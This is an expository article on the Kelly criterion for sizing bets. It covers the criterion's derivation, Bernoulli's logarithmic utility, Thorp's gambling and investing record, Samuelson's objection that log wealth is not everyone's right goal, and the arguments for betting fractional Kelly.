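# The Kelly criterion and the debate over log wealth and expected value

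## What does the Kelly criterion tell a bettor to do, and why?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of one's wealth to stake on a favorable bet. The bettor stakes the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, rather than her expected wealth, which is the more obvious goal. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in 1956. Card counters and fund managers adopted it, and in finance it is also called the growth-optimal strategy or the geometric mean criterion. Supporters point to its effect on wealth over a long run of bets. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that even if a Kelly bettor is almost certain to come out ahead in the long run, maximizing the logarithm is not the right goal for everyone.

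### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor who starts with $100 can bet any amount she has on heads, as often as she likes. The bet pays even money, so each $1 she stakes returns $2 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. How much should she stake on each toss?

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a dollar on heads, that is 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $0 = $1.20. Every dollar she stakes gains 20 cents in expectation, and every dollar she holds back gains nothing, so she maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything on every toss. Her expected wealth after N tosses is then 1.2ᴺ times her starting wealth, so $100 becomes about $619 in expectation after ten tosses.

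But the $619 comes entirely from the case where all ten tosses land heads, which leaves her with $102,400. The chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases she is broke.

A person who values every extra dollar as much as the last should take this deal. Economists call such a person risk neutral, or say that she has linear utility. A utility function assigns to each level of wealth its worth to a particular person, and expected-utility theory is the view that a rational person maximizes her average utility rather than her average wealth. Under log utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount, so going from $100 to $200 is as good as going from $1 million to $2 million. Halving wealth reduces utility by as much as doubling it adds. Going broke is infinitely bad, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a bettor with log utility would never stake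 everything on a coin flip she could lose.

If she stakes $20 of her $100 on heads, her expected log wealth is 0.6 log 120 + 0.4 log 80, which equals the logarithm of 102.03. Making the bet is therefore worth as much to her as having $102.03 for certain, which economists call the certainty equivalent. If she stakes $40, the certainty equivalent is $99.76, so she would rather keep her $100 than make that bet, even though its expected gain is $8.

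### Bernoulli's logarithm

Log utility is two centuries older than Kelly's rule and came from a puzzle about a game with no upper limit on its prizes. Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two ducats if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and twice as much for each additional toss. The first toss adds ½ × 1 ducat to Paul's expected winnings, the second adds ¼ × 2, and the third adds ⅛ × 4. Each of the infinitely many terms equals half a ducat, so the expected value is infinite. A player who cared only about expected money would pay everything he owned for one play, even though he would win two ducats or less three times out of four.

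Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. His cousin Daniel answered it in a 1738 Latin paper, translated in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. The problem is now called the St Petersburg paradox, after the academy that published his answer. Daniel Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's wealth, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. The enormous prizes then add little to the game's value, because each further toss halves the probability but raises the logarithm of the prize by only a fixed amount. Bernoulli valued the game at about 4 ducats for a player with 100 ducats and about 6 for a player with 1,000. The most each player should pay for a ticket is close to the game's value for that player. A player with log utility would need a fortune of nearly 300 billion ducats to justify paying 20.

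It is less clear that the puzzle supports the logarithm in particular. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had already solved it in 1728 using a square root instead, and his answer came to just under 3 ducats. The logarithm also doesn't resolve every such game. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the paradox can be brought back by making the prizes grow faster. A version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* has prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, with the number of zeros doubling at each toss. The base-ten logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Multiplied by its probability, each contributes 1, so the expected utility is infinite again. The same method works against any utility function without an upper limit. Resolving St Petersburg games would therefore be a poor argument for the logarithm if it were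 the only one.

### The gambler with a private wire

Kelly came to gambling from the theory of communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined a rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. The rate got its meaning from a theorem that, with suitable encoding, binary digits can cross the channel at that rate with as few errors as one likes. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly wanted a meaning for the rate in situations where nobody encodes anything. One could assign a penalty to each kind of error, but the penalties would depend on facts outside the channel. He chose gambling because it is a real situation in which information has a value that nobody has to stipulate.

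Kelly's gambler has a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while bookmakers still take bets at even money. If the wire never errs, he bets everything and doubles his money each time. If the wire is noisy, each report is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. (With q = 0.6, this is the same bet as the earlier coin.) Betting everything still maximizes his expected capital, which after N bets is (2q)ᴺ times what he started with. Kelly remarked that this would be little comfort, because the gambler would probably be broke.

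Let the gambler instead stake a fixed fraction f of his capital every time. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses in N bets he has

V = (1 + f)ᵂ × (1 − f)ᴸ × his starting capital.

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Take the logarithm of V relative to the start and divide by N, and the result is the average change in log wealth per bet:

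(W/N) log(1 + f) + (L/N) log(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, W/N approaches q and L/N approaches p as the bets go on. The growth rate therefore settles at

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative of G to zero gives q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), so the best f is q − p. This is the only peak, because the slope of G falls steadily as f rises. For the 60% coin, the best f is 0.6 − 0.4, so the bettor stakes 20% of current wealth on every toss, which is called full Kelly.

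At the peak, 1 + f equals 2q and 1 − f equals 2p. With logarithms to base two, so that a growth rate of 1 means a doubling with every bet, the maximum comes to

G = 1 + q log q + p log p,

and this is exactly Shannon's rate for that channel. For the 60% coin it is 0.029 bits per bet. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits of information per game, and a gambler who uses it as well as possible doubles his money about once every 34 games.

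Kelly used a logarithm because successive bets multiply wealth, logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He said explicitly that it had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. The logarithm does not appear in his example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That gambler's gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected value. Kelly reached the same formula as Bernoulli, but from a premise about reinvestment rather than about what money is worth to people.

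### Other odds, other stakes

If a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the same calculus gives

f = (bq − p)/b.

The numerator is the bettor's edge, her expected gain per dollar, which is why Ziemba and MacLean write the formula as edge divided by odds in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011). If she has no edge, the stake is zero. A bet that pays two to one and wins 40% of the time has an edge of 20 cents on the dollar, the same as the coin's, but the Kelly stake is 10% rather than 20% because the bettor loses more often.

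Kelly found that in a race with many runners, where the track takes no cut, the gambler should spread all his money over the runners in proportion to his own probabilities of each winning, and ignore the posted odds. The coin can be treated as a race with two runners. Betting 60% of his money on heads and 40% on tails leaves him with 120% of it after heads and 80% after tails, exactly as a 20% stake on heads does. When the track takes a cut, he holds some money back, and he may still bet on a runner or two on which his expected gain is negative.

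The growth formula also shows what happens to someone who misses the peak. This is the 60% coin at four stakes, starting from $100:

| Stake on each toss | Growth rate (bits per bet) | Wealth after 100 tosses, 60 of them heads | Expected wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 0.0217 | $450 | $724 |
| 20% (full Kelly) | 0.0290 | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% (double Kelly) | −0.0035 | $78 | about $220,000 |
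| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | about $8.3 billion |

Past the Kelly stake, the last two columns move in opposite directions. Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky sequences pull up the average, but a bettor who wins only as often as expected ends up with less as the stake grows.

In general, when the edge is small, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly amount gets roughly c(2 − c) times the maximum growth, as Edward Thorp, the mathematician who took Kelly's rule into the casinos, shows in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). Half Kelly therefore keeps about three quarters of the growth, and double Kelly brings it to about zero. For the 60% coin, growth reaches zero at a stake of just under 39%, slightly less than double Kelly. A bettor who keeps staking more than that will see her wealth shrink toward nothing, even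 though the coin favors her. Staking somewhat too little loses about as much growth as staking too much by the same amount, but the larger stake also brings larger swings, which is one reason many users of the rule bet less than it prescribes.

### What "the long run" means here

Kelly claimed that if two gamblers play forever, one always staking the fraction q − p of his wealth and the other a different fixed fraction, the first will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead. On average, the gap in their log wealth grows by a constant amount per bet, and over enough bets this growth outweighs the effect of luck. Kelly noted that he had compared his gambler only with others who never vary their fraction.

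The statistician Leo Breiman removed that restriction in 1961. His *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* lets rivals change their stakes however they like in response to past results. Breiman proved that the ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one, so no system ends up infinitely far ahead of Kelly. If the rival's shortfall in expected log growth adds up without bound, the ratio goes to zero, and the Kelly bettor becomes richer than the rival by a factor that grows without limit. But a rival who sits out ten tosses and then bets full Kelly forever stays only a finite factor behind.

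He also asked how long it takes to reach a given fortune. As the target grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time than Kelly's, and for a target of any size Kelly's expected time exceeds a rival's by at most a constant, the same for all rivals and all targets. (The theorem needs a technical condition that ordinary odds usually meet.)

Kelly is generally not the best strategy for reaching a fixed target in a fixed number of tosses. Thorp gives the extreme case of a bettor who must multiply her money by 1,024 in ten even-money bets. She can succeed only by staking everything every time, so a Kelly bettor has no chance. With the 60% coin, however, staking everything works only 0.6% of the time, so the Kelly bettor's chance is just 0.6 percentage points below the best possible. Breiman proved that in coin-tossing games this gap shrinks toward zero as the number of tosses grows, whatever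 the target.

Kelly's result holds "with probability one", which means that the infinite sequences of bets in which his gambler fails to get ahead for good have a total probability of zero. Such sequences are still possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin could land tails every time forever, even though the probability is zero. The result also doesn't guarantee the Kelly bettor a lead by any particular toss. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, she is ahead of a half-Kelly bettor on the same tosses only about seven times in ten.

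With a smaller edge, a Kelly bettor needs many more bets to be confident of finishing ahead. Thorp worked through a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2% of wealth. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor leads someone who stakes 1% or 3% by only half a standard deviation, so she has about a 69% chance of being ahead. Raising that chance to 98% takes 160,000 tosses. Throughout, a bettor who stakes everything on each toss has higher expected wealth than the Kelly bettor, which is consistent with the theorems.

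### Thorp at the tables and in the market

In 1959 Thorp was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using an IBM 704 computer to work out how the odds in blackjack change as cards leave the deck. According to *a winning hand*, a UC Irvine Libraries exhibit on his work, he concluded that a player who kept track of the cards could win about $125 an hour under a $500 betting limit. To publish the result, he needed a member of the National Academy of Sciences to forward it. He found Shannon, who showed him Kelly's paper in 1960.

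A blackjack player can count cards to learn when the odds favor him, and use Kelly's rule to decide how much to bet. A card counter's edge ranges from about −5% to +10% depending on the cards left in the deck, by Ziemba and MacLean's figures, and averages about 2% if he bets more when it is high. For an even-money bet the Kelly fraction equals the edge, so a player with $10,000 and a 2% advantage would bet about $200. Thorp bet somewhat less, because some hands pay more than even money, which increases the variance, and because a player has to make small bets on bad hands while he waits for good ones. Thorp calculated the effect of these small bets in a simplified game where the player's chance of winning is 51% on half the hands and 49% on the other half. If the player must bet a third as much on the bad hands as on the good ones, his best stake on the good ones falls from 2% of his bankroll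 to 1.2%.

Emanuel Kimmel, a former bookmaker, funded the first serious trial. Thorp told the journalist Terence Loose that Kimmel wanted to take $100,000 to Nevada, but that they settled on $10,000 because the larger sum made Thorp nervous. They more than doubled it in a few days, according to the public radio station KUNR (2017). Thorp published the method in 1962 in *Beat the Dealer*, which sold over a million copies.

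Thorp tried the rule on sports in 1994, with a $50,000 bankroll and a system that a young computer scientist had brought him. The typical edge was about 6%. After 101 days and about $2 million in total stakes, the profit was $123,000, while the model had predicted roughly $89,000. Thorp attributed the difference partly to luck and partly to his deliberately conservative estimates of the edges. He stopped because someone in Nevada had to carry cash between casinos, and because his other business paid better.

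That business was securities, where an investor can only estimate the odds and a stock can end the year at any price. Thorp's formula for this case divides the expected return above the riskless interest rate by the variance of the return. He illustrated it with rough historical figures for the S&P 500 stock index: an 11% return, 6% interest and a standard deviation of 15%. The Kelly stake is 0.05/0.0225, or 2.22 times the investor's wealth, so she should borrow $1.22 for every dollar of her own. If she has to pay 8% on the loan, the stake drops to 1.33 times her wealth.

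Thorp's partnership began allocating its assets by the Kelly criterion in November 1969. It specialized in hedged positions, buying one security and selling a related one short. In the first 20 months it gained 39.9%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 4.2%. By May 1998, Thorp reports, the partnership and its successors had compounded at about 20% a year for 28 and a half years, with a standard deviation of about 6% and almost no correlation with the market. He counted some 1.25 million separate bets averaging $65,000 each, about $80 billion in all, and argued that luck was unlikely to explain the results over so many bets.

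That seems right, and it makes it likely that Thorp had an edge. It is much weaker evidence that Kelly stakes are better than other stakes, because he had no second fund with the same positions in different sizes. The fund was also far below full Kelly by his own formula. With a 20% return, a standard deviation of 6%, and the 6% interest rate he assumes elsewhere, the formula calls for positions almost 40 times as large as the ones he held.

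## Does winning in the long run make log wealth the right goal?

Kelly said that his reason for using the logarithm had "nothing to do with" what money is worth to the gambler. But earlier in the same paper, he acknowledged that one might still want the gambler to bet everything to maximize his expected capital. He agreed that if the game stops after N bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. He then turned to a game that never stops, where his gambler gets ahead and stays ahead, and wrote that he would "at any rate" assume the gambler maximizes the growth rate, without defending that goal.

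Real games do stop. Samuelson, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, argued from the 1960s until shortly before his death in 2009 that Kelly's concession applies no matter how large N is.

### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

The argument began over lunch when, as Samuelson tells it in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain. But he said he would gladly take a hundred such bets, because the law of averages would then be on his side. He would lose money over a hundred tosses only if he called at least 67 of them wrong, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of happening.

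Samuelson replied that this was inconsistent. After 99 tosses, whatever their results, the colleague would face a single toss of the kind he refuses, so he would do better to stop. A hundred tosses are therefore worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The proof requires the colleague to dislike the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, and Samuelson warned against applying the theorem when this strict condition isn't met. A person with log utility turns down this bet only if she has less than $200, so a few early wins could change her mind. Kelly's bettor, however, stakes a fraction of her wealth rather than a fixed sum. People have constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) if they are willing to risk the same fraction of their wealth however rich they are. Linear, square-root and log utility all have this property.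 If a person with CRRA finds a fraction too large at one level of wealth, she finds it too large at every level, so the backward argument holds.

Samuelson also considered people who, instead of maximizing expected utility, always choose whichever option is more likely to leave them better off. Their preferences can run in a circle. Suppose bet X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while bet Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. Such a person prefers X to not betting, and not betting to Z. But if the bets are independent, Z turns out better than X about 74% of the time, so he also prefers Z to X. This is a good reason to reject the rule in general, but it is less damaging to Kelly. Among gamblers who each stake a fixed fraction forever, the one with the higher growth rate wins, and because growth rates can be ranked, no such circle can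 arise.

### Samuelson's case against the Kelly rule

Samuelson turned on the Kelly rule itself in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971). Together with the 1963 paper, it gives an argument with four premises:

1. A person should choose the strategy with the highest expected utility of final wealth, by her own utility function.
2. Over enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes a different fraction.
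3. Expected utility depends on how much a person has in every possible case. The chance of finishing ahead depends only on who has more.
4. The cases in which the Kelly bettor falls behind become rarer as the bets go on, but the gap in those cases becomes larger, and for CRRA utilities other than the logarithm the second effect keeps up with the first.

So even though Kelly's strategy is almost certain to win, that doesn't make it even approximately the best one for a person with such a utility function, however long the horizon.

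Samuelson fully accepted that the Kelly bettor was almost certain to win, and he said so again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), a three-page paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He began by saying that a person who makes his mean log of wealth as big as he can will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". Samuelson himself bet to suit his own taste for risk, and he argued that losing to the Kelly bettor gave him no reason to change that taste.

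Samuelson found that no fixed fraction is optimal if utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, which puts it outside the CRRA family. The best strategy then usually takes more risk than Kelly's when the bettor is poor and less when she is rich.

### Tom, Dick and Harriet

Samuelson illustrated the objection with an example in letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor and one of the Kelly rule's main advocates. Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) gives the example. In each period, a stock multiplies the money in it by 4 or by ¼, with equal chance, and cash earns nothing. Three investors differ only in their utility functions. For wealth w, Tom's utility is the square root of w, Dick's is the logarithm of w, and Harriet's is −1/w, which makes her the most cautious of the three.

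An investor who puts a share x of her wealth in the stock multiplies her wealth by 1 + 3x in a good period and by 1 − ¾x in a bad one. The best x makes the derivative of her expected utility zero. For Dick this gives 3/(1 + 3x) = ¾/(1 − ¾x), so x is ½. The same steps give 1 for Tom and 2/9 for Harriet.

| Investor | Utility | Best share in stock | Certainty equivalent of $1 invested at that share | Certainty equivalent of $1 invested at Dick's 50% |
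|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | √w | 100% | $1.56 | $1.41 |
| Dick | log w | 50% | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Harriet | −1/w | 22% | $1.11 | $1.00 |

If either of the others copies Dick's share, that person's certainty equivalent falls to exactly 0.9 of what it could have been. Harriet values Dick's mix of stock and cash no more than cash alone.

This harm grows with the number of periods, and the law of large numbers does not reduce it. For these utility functions, certainty equivalents multiply from one period to the next, just as wealth does, so after N periods the follower has 0.9ᴺ of the best value. After ten periods that is about 35%. If Harriet starts with $100, ten periods of investing her own way are worth $287 to her, while ten periods of Dick's way are still worth $100.

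Dick will nevertheless probably be the richest of the three. After 100 periods, he has about a 96% chance of being ahead of Harriet and a more than 99.9% chance of being ahead of Tom. Tom stakes twice the Kelly amount, and if half his periods are good, he finishes exactly where he started. Ziemba says that Tom will eventually go bankrupt, which is a little too strong for this example. Tom's log wealth is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount each period. Given enough time, his fortune will therefore drop below any given level and also climb above any given level, and he accepts the drops for the sake of the rare climbs.

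None of this is an argument against having log utility. In an essay for *Institutional Investor*, written when he was 89, Samuelson cast himself as Dick and his more cautious wife as Harriet. He wrote that the two should hold different shares of their wealth in stocks, but that each should hold the same share at 60 as at 30.

### The replies

Ziemba reports that the investment firm Fidelity asked him in 2011 to explain Samuelson's objections, and he thinks the objections are part of the reason most finance academics don't recommend Kelly strategies. He calls Samuelson's points "theoretically correct". Maximizing expected log wealth maximizes expected utility only for people with log utility, and Ziemba says no Kelly supporter claimed otherwise. He defends the rule on the grounds that it has worked for investors who face long runs of favorable bets. That may be a good reason for some people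 to use it, but it doesn't refute Samuelson's argument.

Samuelson assumes that a person's utility for final wealth stays the same whether the game lasts ten periods or a thousand. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, replied in a passage Ziemba quotes that one could instead hold fixed the utility of the growth rate achieved. As the game gets longer, the growth rate of any fixed strategy settles to a single number, so anyone who prefers more growth to less will end up choosing Kelly's strategy or something very close to it.

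This is correct, but it requires odd preferences about money. After ten periods, money growing at 6% a period is worth about 10% more than money growing at 5%. After a thousand periods, it is worth about 13,000 times as much. A person whose utility depends only on the growth rate must regard these as equally large improvements. Samuelson had already dismissed the related goal of maximizing the expected average compound return as arbitrary. Markowitz himself thought it fair to say that the Kelly portfolio "does better in the long run", but not that an investor with a finite life should therefore buy it.

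In a 1993 paper, David Luenberger, an engineer at Stanford, assumed that investors have preferences over infinite sequences of wealth rather than final wealth, and that changing any finite number of entries makes no difference to them. Some of these investors maximize expected log wealth, and the rest trade off the mean of log wealth against its variance. The result gives a reason to use log wealth that doesn't depend on Bernoulli's claim about the value of money. But such investors don't care how much they have when they retire, and Ziemba admits that results of this kind have little to do with most uses of the Kelly rule.

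In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), the physicist Ole Peters objects that an expected value averages over many parallel copies of a gambler, whereas an actual gambler lives through one sequence of bets and should care about her average growth over time. When bets multiply wealth, that average equals the expected change in log wealth, so Peters gets Bernoulli's formula without a utility function, and he complains that people can abuse the freedom to choose one to justify reckless behavior. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) provides some evidence that people bet as he predicts. Its subjects acted roughly as if they had log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to it. But the economists' objection to growth-rate goals, which Samuelson made 40 years before Peters's paper, applies to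 Peters too. The time average correctly describes what will almost surely happen to a gambler's growth rate, and Harriet can accept this and still ask why she should maximize that rate.

### Kelly bets with the wrong probabilities

Dick's strategy turns out to be closer to Tom's and Harriet's than the dispute suggests. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, prove that over a long horizon every CRRA investor holds a Kelly portfolio, but one calculated for distorted probabilities. (This Samuelson is Larry Samuelson, an economist at Yale.)

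Final wealth in the example depends only on the share of periods that turn out well. The law of large numbers makes this share almost certain to be close to one half, and the probability of any other share, say 80%, shrinks exponentially as the number of periods grows. But an investor's wealth at that share also changes exponentially. Her expected utility is the sum, over all possible shares, of each share's probability multiplied by the utility of the resulting wealth. Over a long horizon, the term with the largest exponent dominates this sum, so she can plan for the share in that term and ignore the rest.

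Write g(q) for a portfolio's growth rate when a share q of the periods are good, and I(q) for the rate at which the probability of that share shrinks. A number η measures risk aversion. It is 0 for linear utility, ½ for Tom, 1 for Dick and 2 for Harriet. An investor with η below 1 evaluates a portfolio at the q that maximizes

g(q) − I(q)/(1 − η),

and an investor with η above 1 evaluates it at the q that minimizes

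g(q) + I(q)/(η − 1).

The first kind of investor is therefore an optimist and the second a pessimist. As η approaches 1 from either side, the penalty for departing from the true probabilities becomes infinite, so an investor with log utility (η = 1) uses the true probabilities.

In Samuelson's example, weighting the two outcomes by their utilities gives the distorted probabilities. With everything in the stock, Tom's utility is √4 = 2 after a good period and √¼ = ½ after a bad one. The weights are four to one, so he acts as if the good outcome had a probability of 0.8. At Harriet's best share, her wealth is multiplied by 5/3 or 5/6. Her utility, −1/w, is twice as bad in the second case, so she acts as if the good outcome had a probability of 1/3. A Kelly bettor who believed that the good outcome had probability q would put (5q − 1)/3 of her wealth in the stock, which is 100% for Tom's 0.8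 and 2/9 for Harriet's 1/3.

As a result, Eden and colleagues show, a CRRA investor with a long enough horizon would not give up even a tiny fixed part of her growth rate for a perfect forecast of the share of good periods. She already has the best portfolio for the one share that dominates her expected utility, and her gains from the forecast at all other shares would be negligible by comparison.

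These results make Samuelson's argument precise, but they can also make it look less attractive. Suppose Harriet has $1 million to invest over 100 periods, and someone offers her $37 billion instead if she will invest it Dick's way. By her utility function she should refuse, because 0.9¹⁰⁰ is slightly less than 1 in 37,000. Yet accepting would leave her richer in all but about one case in a million. Her refusal depends on disasters such as 80 bad periods out of 100, and the chance of that many is less than one in a billion. In that case, the $37 billion invested Dick's way would shrink to about $160, while her $1 million invested her own way would shrink to about $12,700.

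One could conclude either that nobody has Harriet's utility function all the way down to $160, or that expected utility is the wrong standard when a single decision has to cover so many periods. Eden and colleagues take no side, but they are open to the idea that applying the theory to very long horizons stretches it "beyond plausibility". If so, the weak point is Samuelson's premise that people should maximize expected utility, which most of his opponents in finance never questioned. Rejecting that premise would not be enough to justify Kelly's rule, because one would still need another reason to prefer the typical outcome.

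### Can one argue for Kelly without log utility?

Two writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, addressed that question in 2021. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argued that people talk too much about utility and too little about repetition. He borrowed Peters's example of a stock that either gains 50% or loses 40% each period, with equal chance. Its expected return is 5% a period, but one gain and one loss cost an investor 10% if she keeps all her money in the stock, and earn her about 0.8% if she keeps only a tenth in it. SimonM wrote that anyone who bets repeatedly has to allow for this, and that Kelly's rule is one way to do so.

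Abram Demski, a researcher who works on decision theory, answered in *Kelly* is *(just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) that repetition alone changes nothing. If the bets are independent, the expected value of the product of their returns is the product of their expected returns. A person with linear utility should therefore stake everything on each of a thousand favorable bets, just as she should on one. If that seems crazy to her, she should conclude that her utility was never linear, even for a single bet.

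Demski then considered the argument that Kelly's rule gives the best typical result, since over many bets it maximizes median wealth. He agreed that it does this, but thought the median a terrible guide in general, because a person who maximizes it doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. He had expected a different argument to succeed, that the more bets a somewhat risk-averse person has ahead of her, the more she should act as if she had log utility, whatever she wants the money for. SimonM's own post convinced him that this argument fails, because it cited a result by the economist Jan Mossin. Mossin showed that when utility is a power function of wealth, as Tom's and Harriet's are, the best choice now is the same however many bets remain.

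Demski allowed one exception. SimonM had listed among Kelly's virtues that no other strategy can beat it more than half the time, and a person who mainly wants to be richer than her neighbors could care about that whatever her utility for money. But the claim is false without a further condition. After one toss of the 60% coin, a rival who stakes 21% is ahead of the Kelly bettor if it lands heads, which happens 60% of the time. The theorem behind the claim, by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, applies when both players can first exchange their starting money for a random amount that averages the same as what they gave up, which removes the advantage of finishing slightly ahead.

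In the comments on his post, SimonM accepted most of Demski's case and said he hadn't been trying to prove that Kelly's rule is right. He doubted that people know their own utility functions, and thought that those who don't still need a sensible way to choose a stake. Demski still thought the rule was decent for people, but only because separate evidence suggests that their utility is roughly logarithmic in money.

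## Why do some people bet less than Kelly, and others more?

People who depart from full Kelly usually question one of the formula's two inputs, the bettor's edge and her wealth. Those who bet less tend to doubt that they know their edge, while those who bet more tend to think that the money in their account is only a small part of what they should count as wealth. Taste matters too, as Samuelson insisted, and many cautious bettors dislike the swings in their wealth.

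### Seven hundred good bets

Ziemba and his colleague Donald Hausch simulated those swings in 1986. Their investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14 cents on the dollar. The bets range from a 57% chance at even money, for which the Kelly stake is 14% of wealth, to a 19% chance at five to one, for which it is 2.8%. Ziemba gives the results of 1,000 runs:

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
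|---|---|---|
| Worst final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Best | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that ended in a loss | 13% | 4.6% |
| Runs that lost more than half | 8.4% | 1% |

Full Kelly multiplied the investor's money by more than 100 in 166 runs, and half Kelly did so in one. But full Kelly was almost three times as likely to leave her with a loss, and in the worst run she lost 98% of her money on bets that all favored her.

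Downey's *Why fractional Kelly?* gives the rule of thumb that a full Kelly bettor has an X% chance of seeing her bankroll fall to X% of where it started. She therefore has an even chance of losing half her starting money at some point. The rule is an approximation for small edges. By the same mathematics, a half-Kelly bettor has only a one-in-eight chance of losing half.

Downey also considers choosing the stake that does best in nine worlds out of ten, rather than in the median world. In 100 tosses of the 60% coin, a bettor at the 10th percentile of luck gets 54 heads, and the best fixed stake for 54 heads is 0.54 − 0.46, or 8%. Someone who wants protection against a moderately unlucky run should therefore bet less than half the Kelly stake.

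A person's utility function can also make smaller bets optimal. If returns follow a lognormal distribution, a common model of stock prices, half Kelly is exactly optimal for someone with Harriet's utility function, −1/w. Ziemba says that Samuelson seemed to think this function explained the data better than the logarithm.

### Sixty-one people and a coin

People who have never heard of Kelly don't settle on a steady fraction, such as half Kelly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could keep their winnings up to a cap of $250, which the experimenters revealed only when a player got close to it.

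In simulations, a player who bet any fixed share between 10% and 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Some doubled their bets after losses. Players who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a run of heads, which suggests they thought tails was due.

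The players' main problem was inconsistency. Their average bet was 15% of their money, less than the Kelly stake, but they made bets that were much too small followed by bets that were much too large. Only five of them said they had heard of the Kelly criterion. The experiment also shows that betting somewhat less than Kelly does little harm when there is a cap. In the simulations, a half-Kelly player did as well as a full-Kelly player, while a player who staked 5% or 40% had only about a 70% chance of reaching the cap.

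### "Never go full Kelly"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even people who know the formula should rarely follow it to the letter. Mowshowitz, in *The Kelly criterion* (2018), lists eight conditions under which full Kelly is correct:

1. The bettor cares only about the long-term growth of her bankroll.
2. Losing all of it would be infinitely bad.
3. She has no fixed costs.
4. Her bets have no minimum or maximum size.
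5. She will have unlimited future opportunities to bet with an edge.
6. She can't add to the bankroll or draw on it except by betting.
7. She can handle the swings.
8. She knows exactly what her edge is.

Mowshowitz says that at least seven of the eight conditions for betting full Kelly are almost never true, and he recommends a quarter to a half of the Kelly stake for anyone who can't replace their bankroll. But some bettors have reason to bet more than Kelly, such as those who have a salary or for whom going broke is merely unpleasant. Mowshowitz accepted this in a follow-up post, and advised people either to bet far more than full Kelly because its assumptions don't hold or to stay well under it.

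He considers the last condition the most important. SimonM (2021), in *Never go full Kelly*, offered two ways to correct for a doubtful edge.

Baker and McHale (2013) showed in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* that a bettor who can only estimate her chances should bet less than Kelly's formula recommends. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a bettor is equally likely to estimate 55% or 65%. By Kelly's formula she stakes 10% or 30% of her bankroll, and her growth rate averages 0.0215 bits per bet. If she cuts every stake by a fifth, to 8% or 24%, the average rises to 0.0232. The cut lowers her growth rate when she has underestimated the coin, but raises it by more when she has overestimated it, because it takes more off the larger stake.

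The size of the best cut follows from an approximation. With a small edge m at even money, a stake f gives a growth rate of about mf − f²/2 (in natural logarithms). Let the bettor's estimates of m be right on average, with standard deviation s, and let her stake k times her estimate. Her stake then averages km and its square averages k²(m² + s²), so her average growth rate is about

km² − k²(m² + s²)/2,

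which is highest when k = m²/(m² + s²). If SR stands for m/s, this is the same as 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), the rule SimonM recommends. In the example, m is 20% and s is 10%, so SR is 2 and k is 0.8. When the uncertainty is as large as the edge, k is one half.

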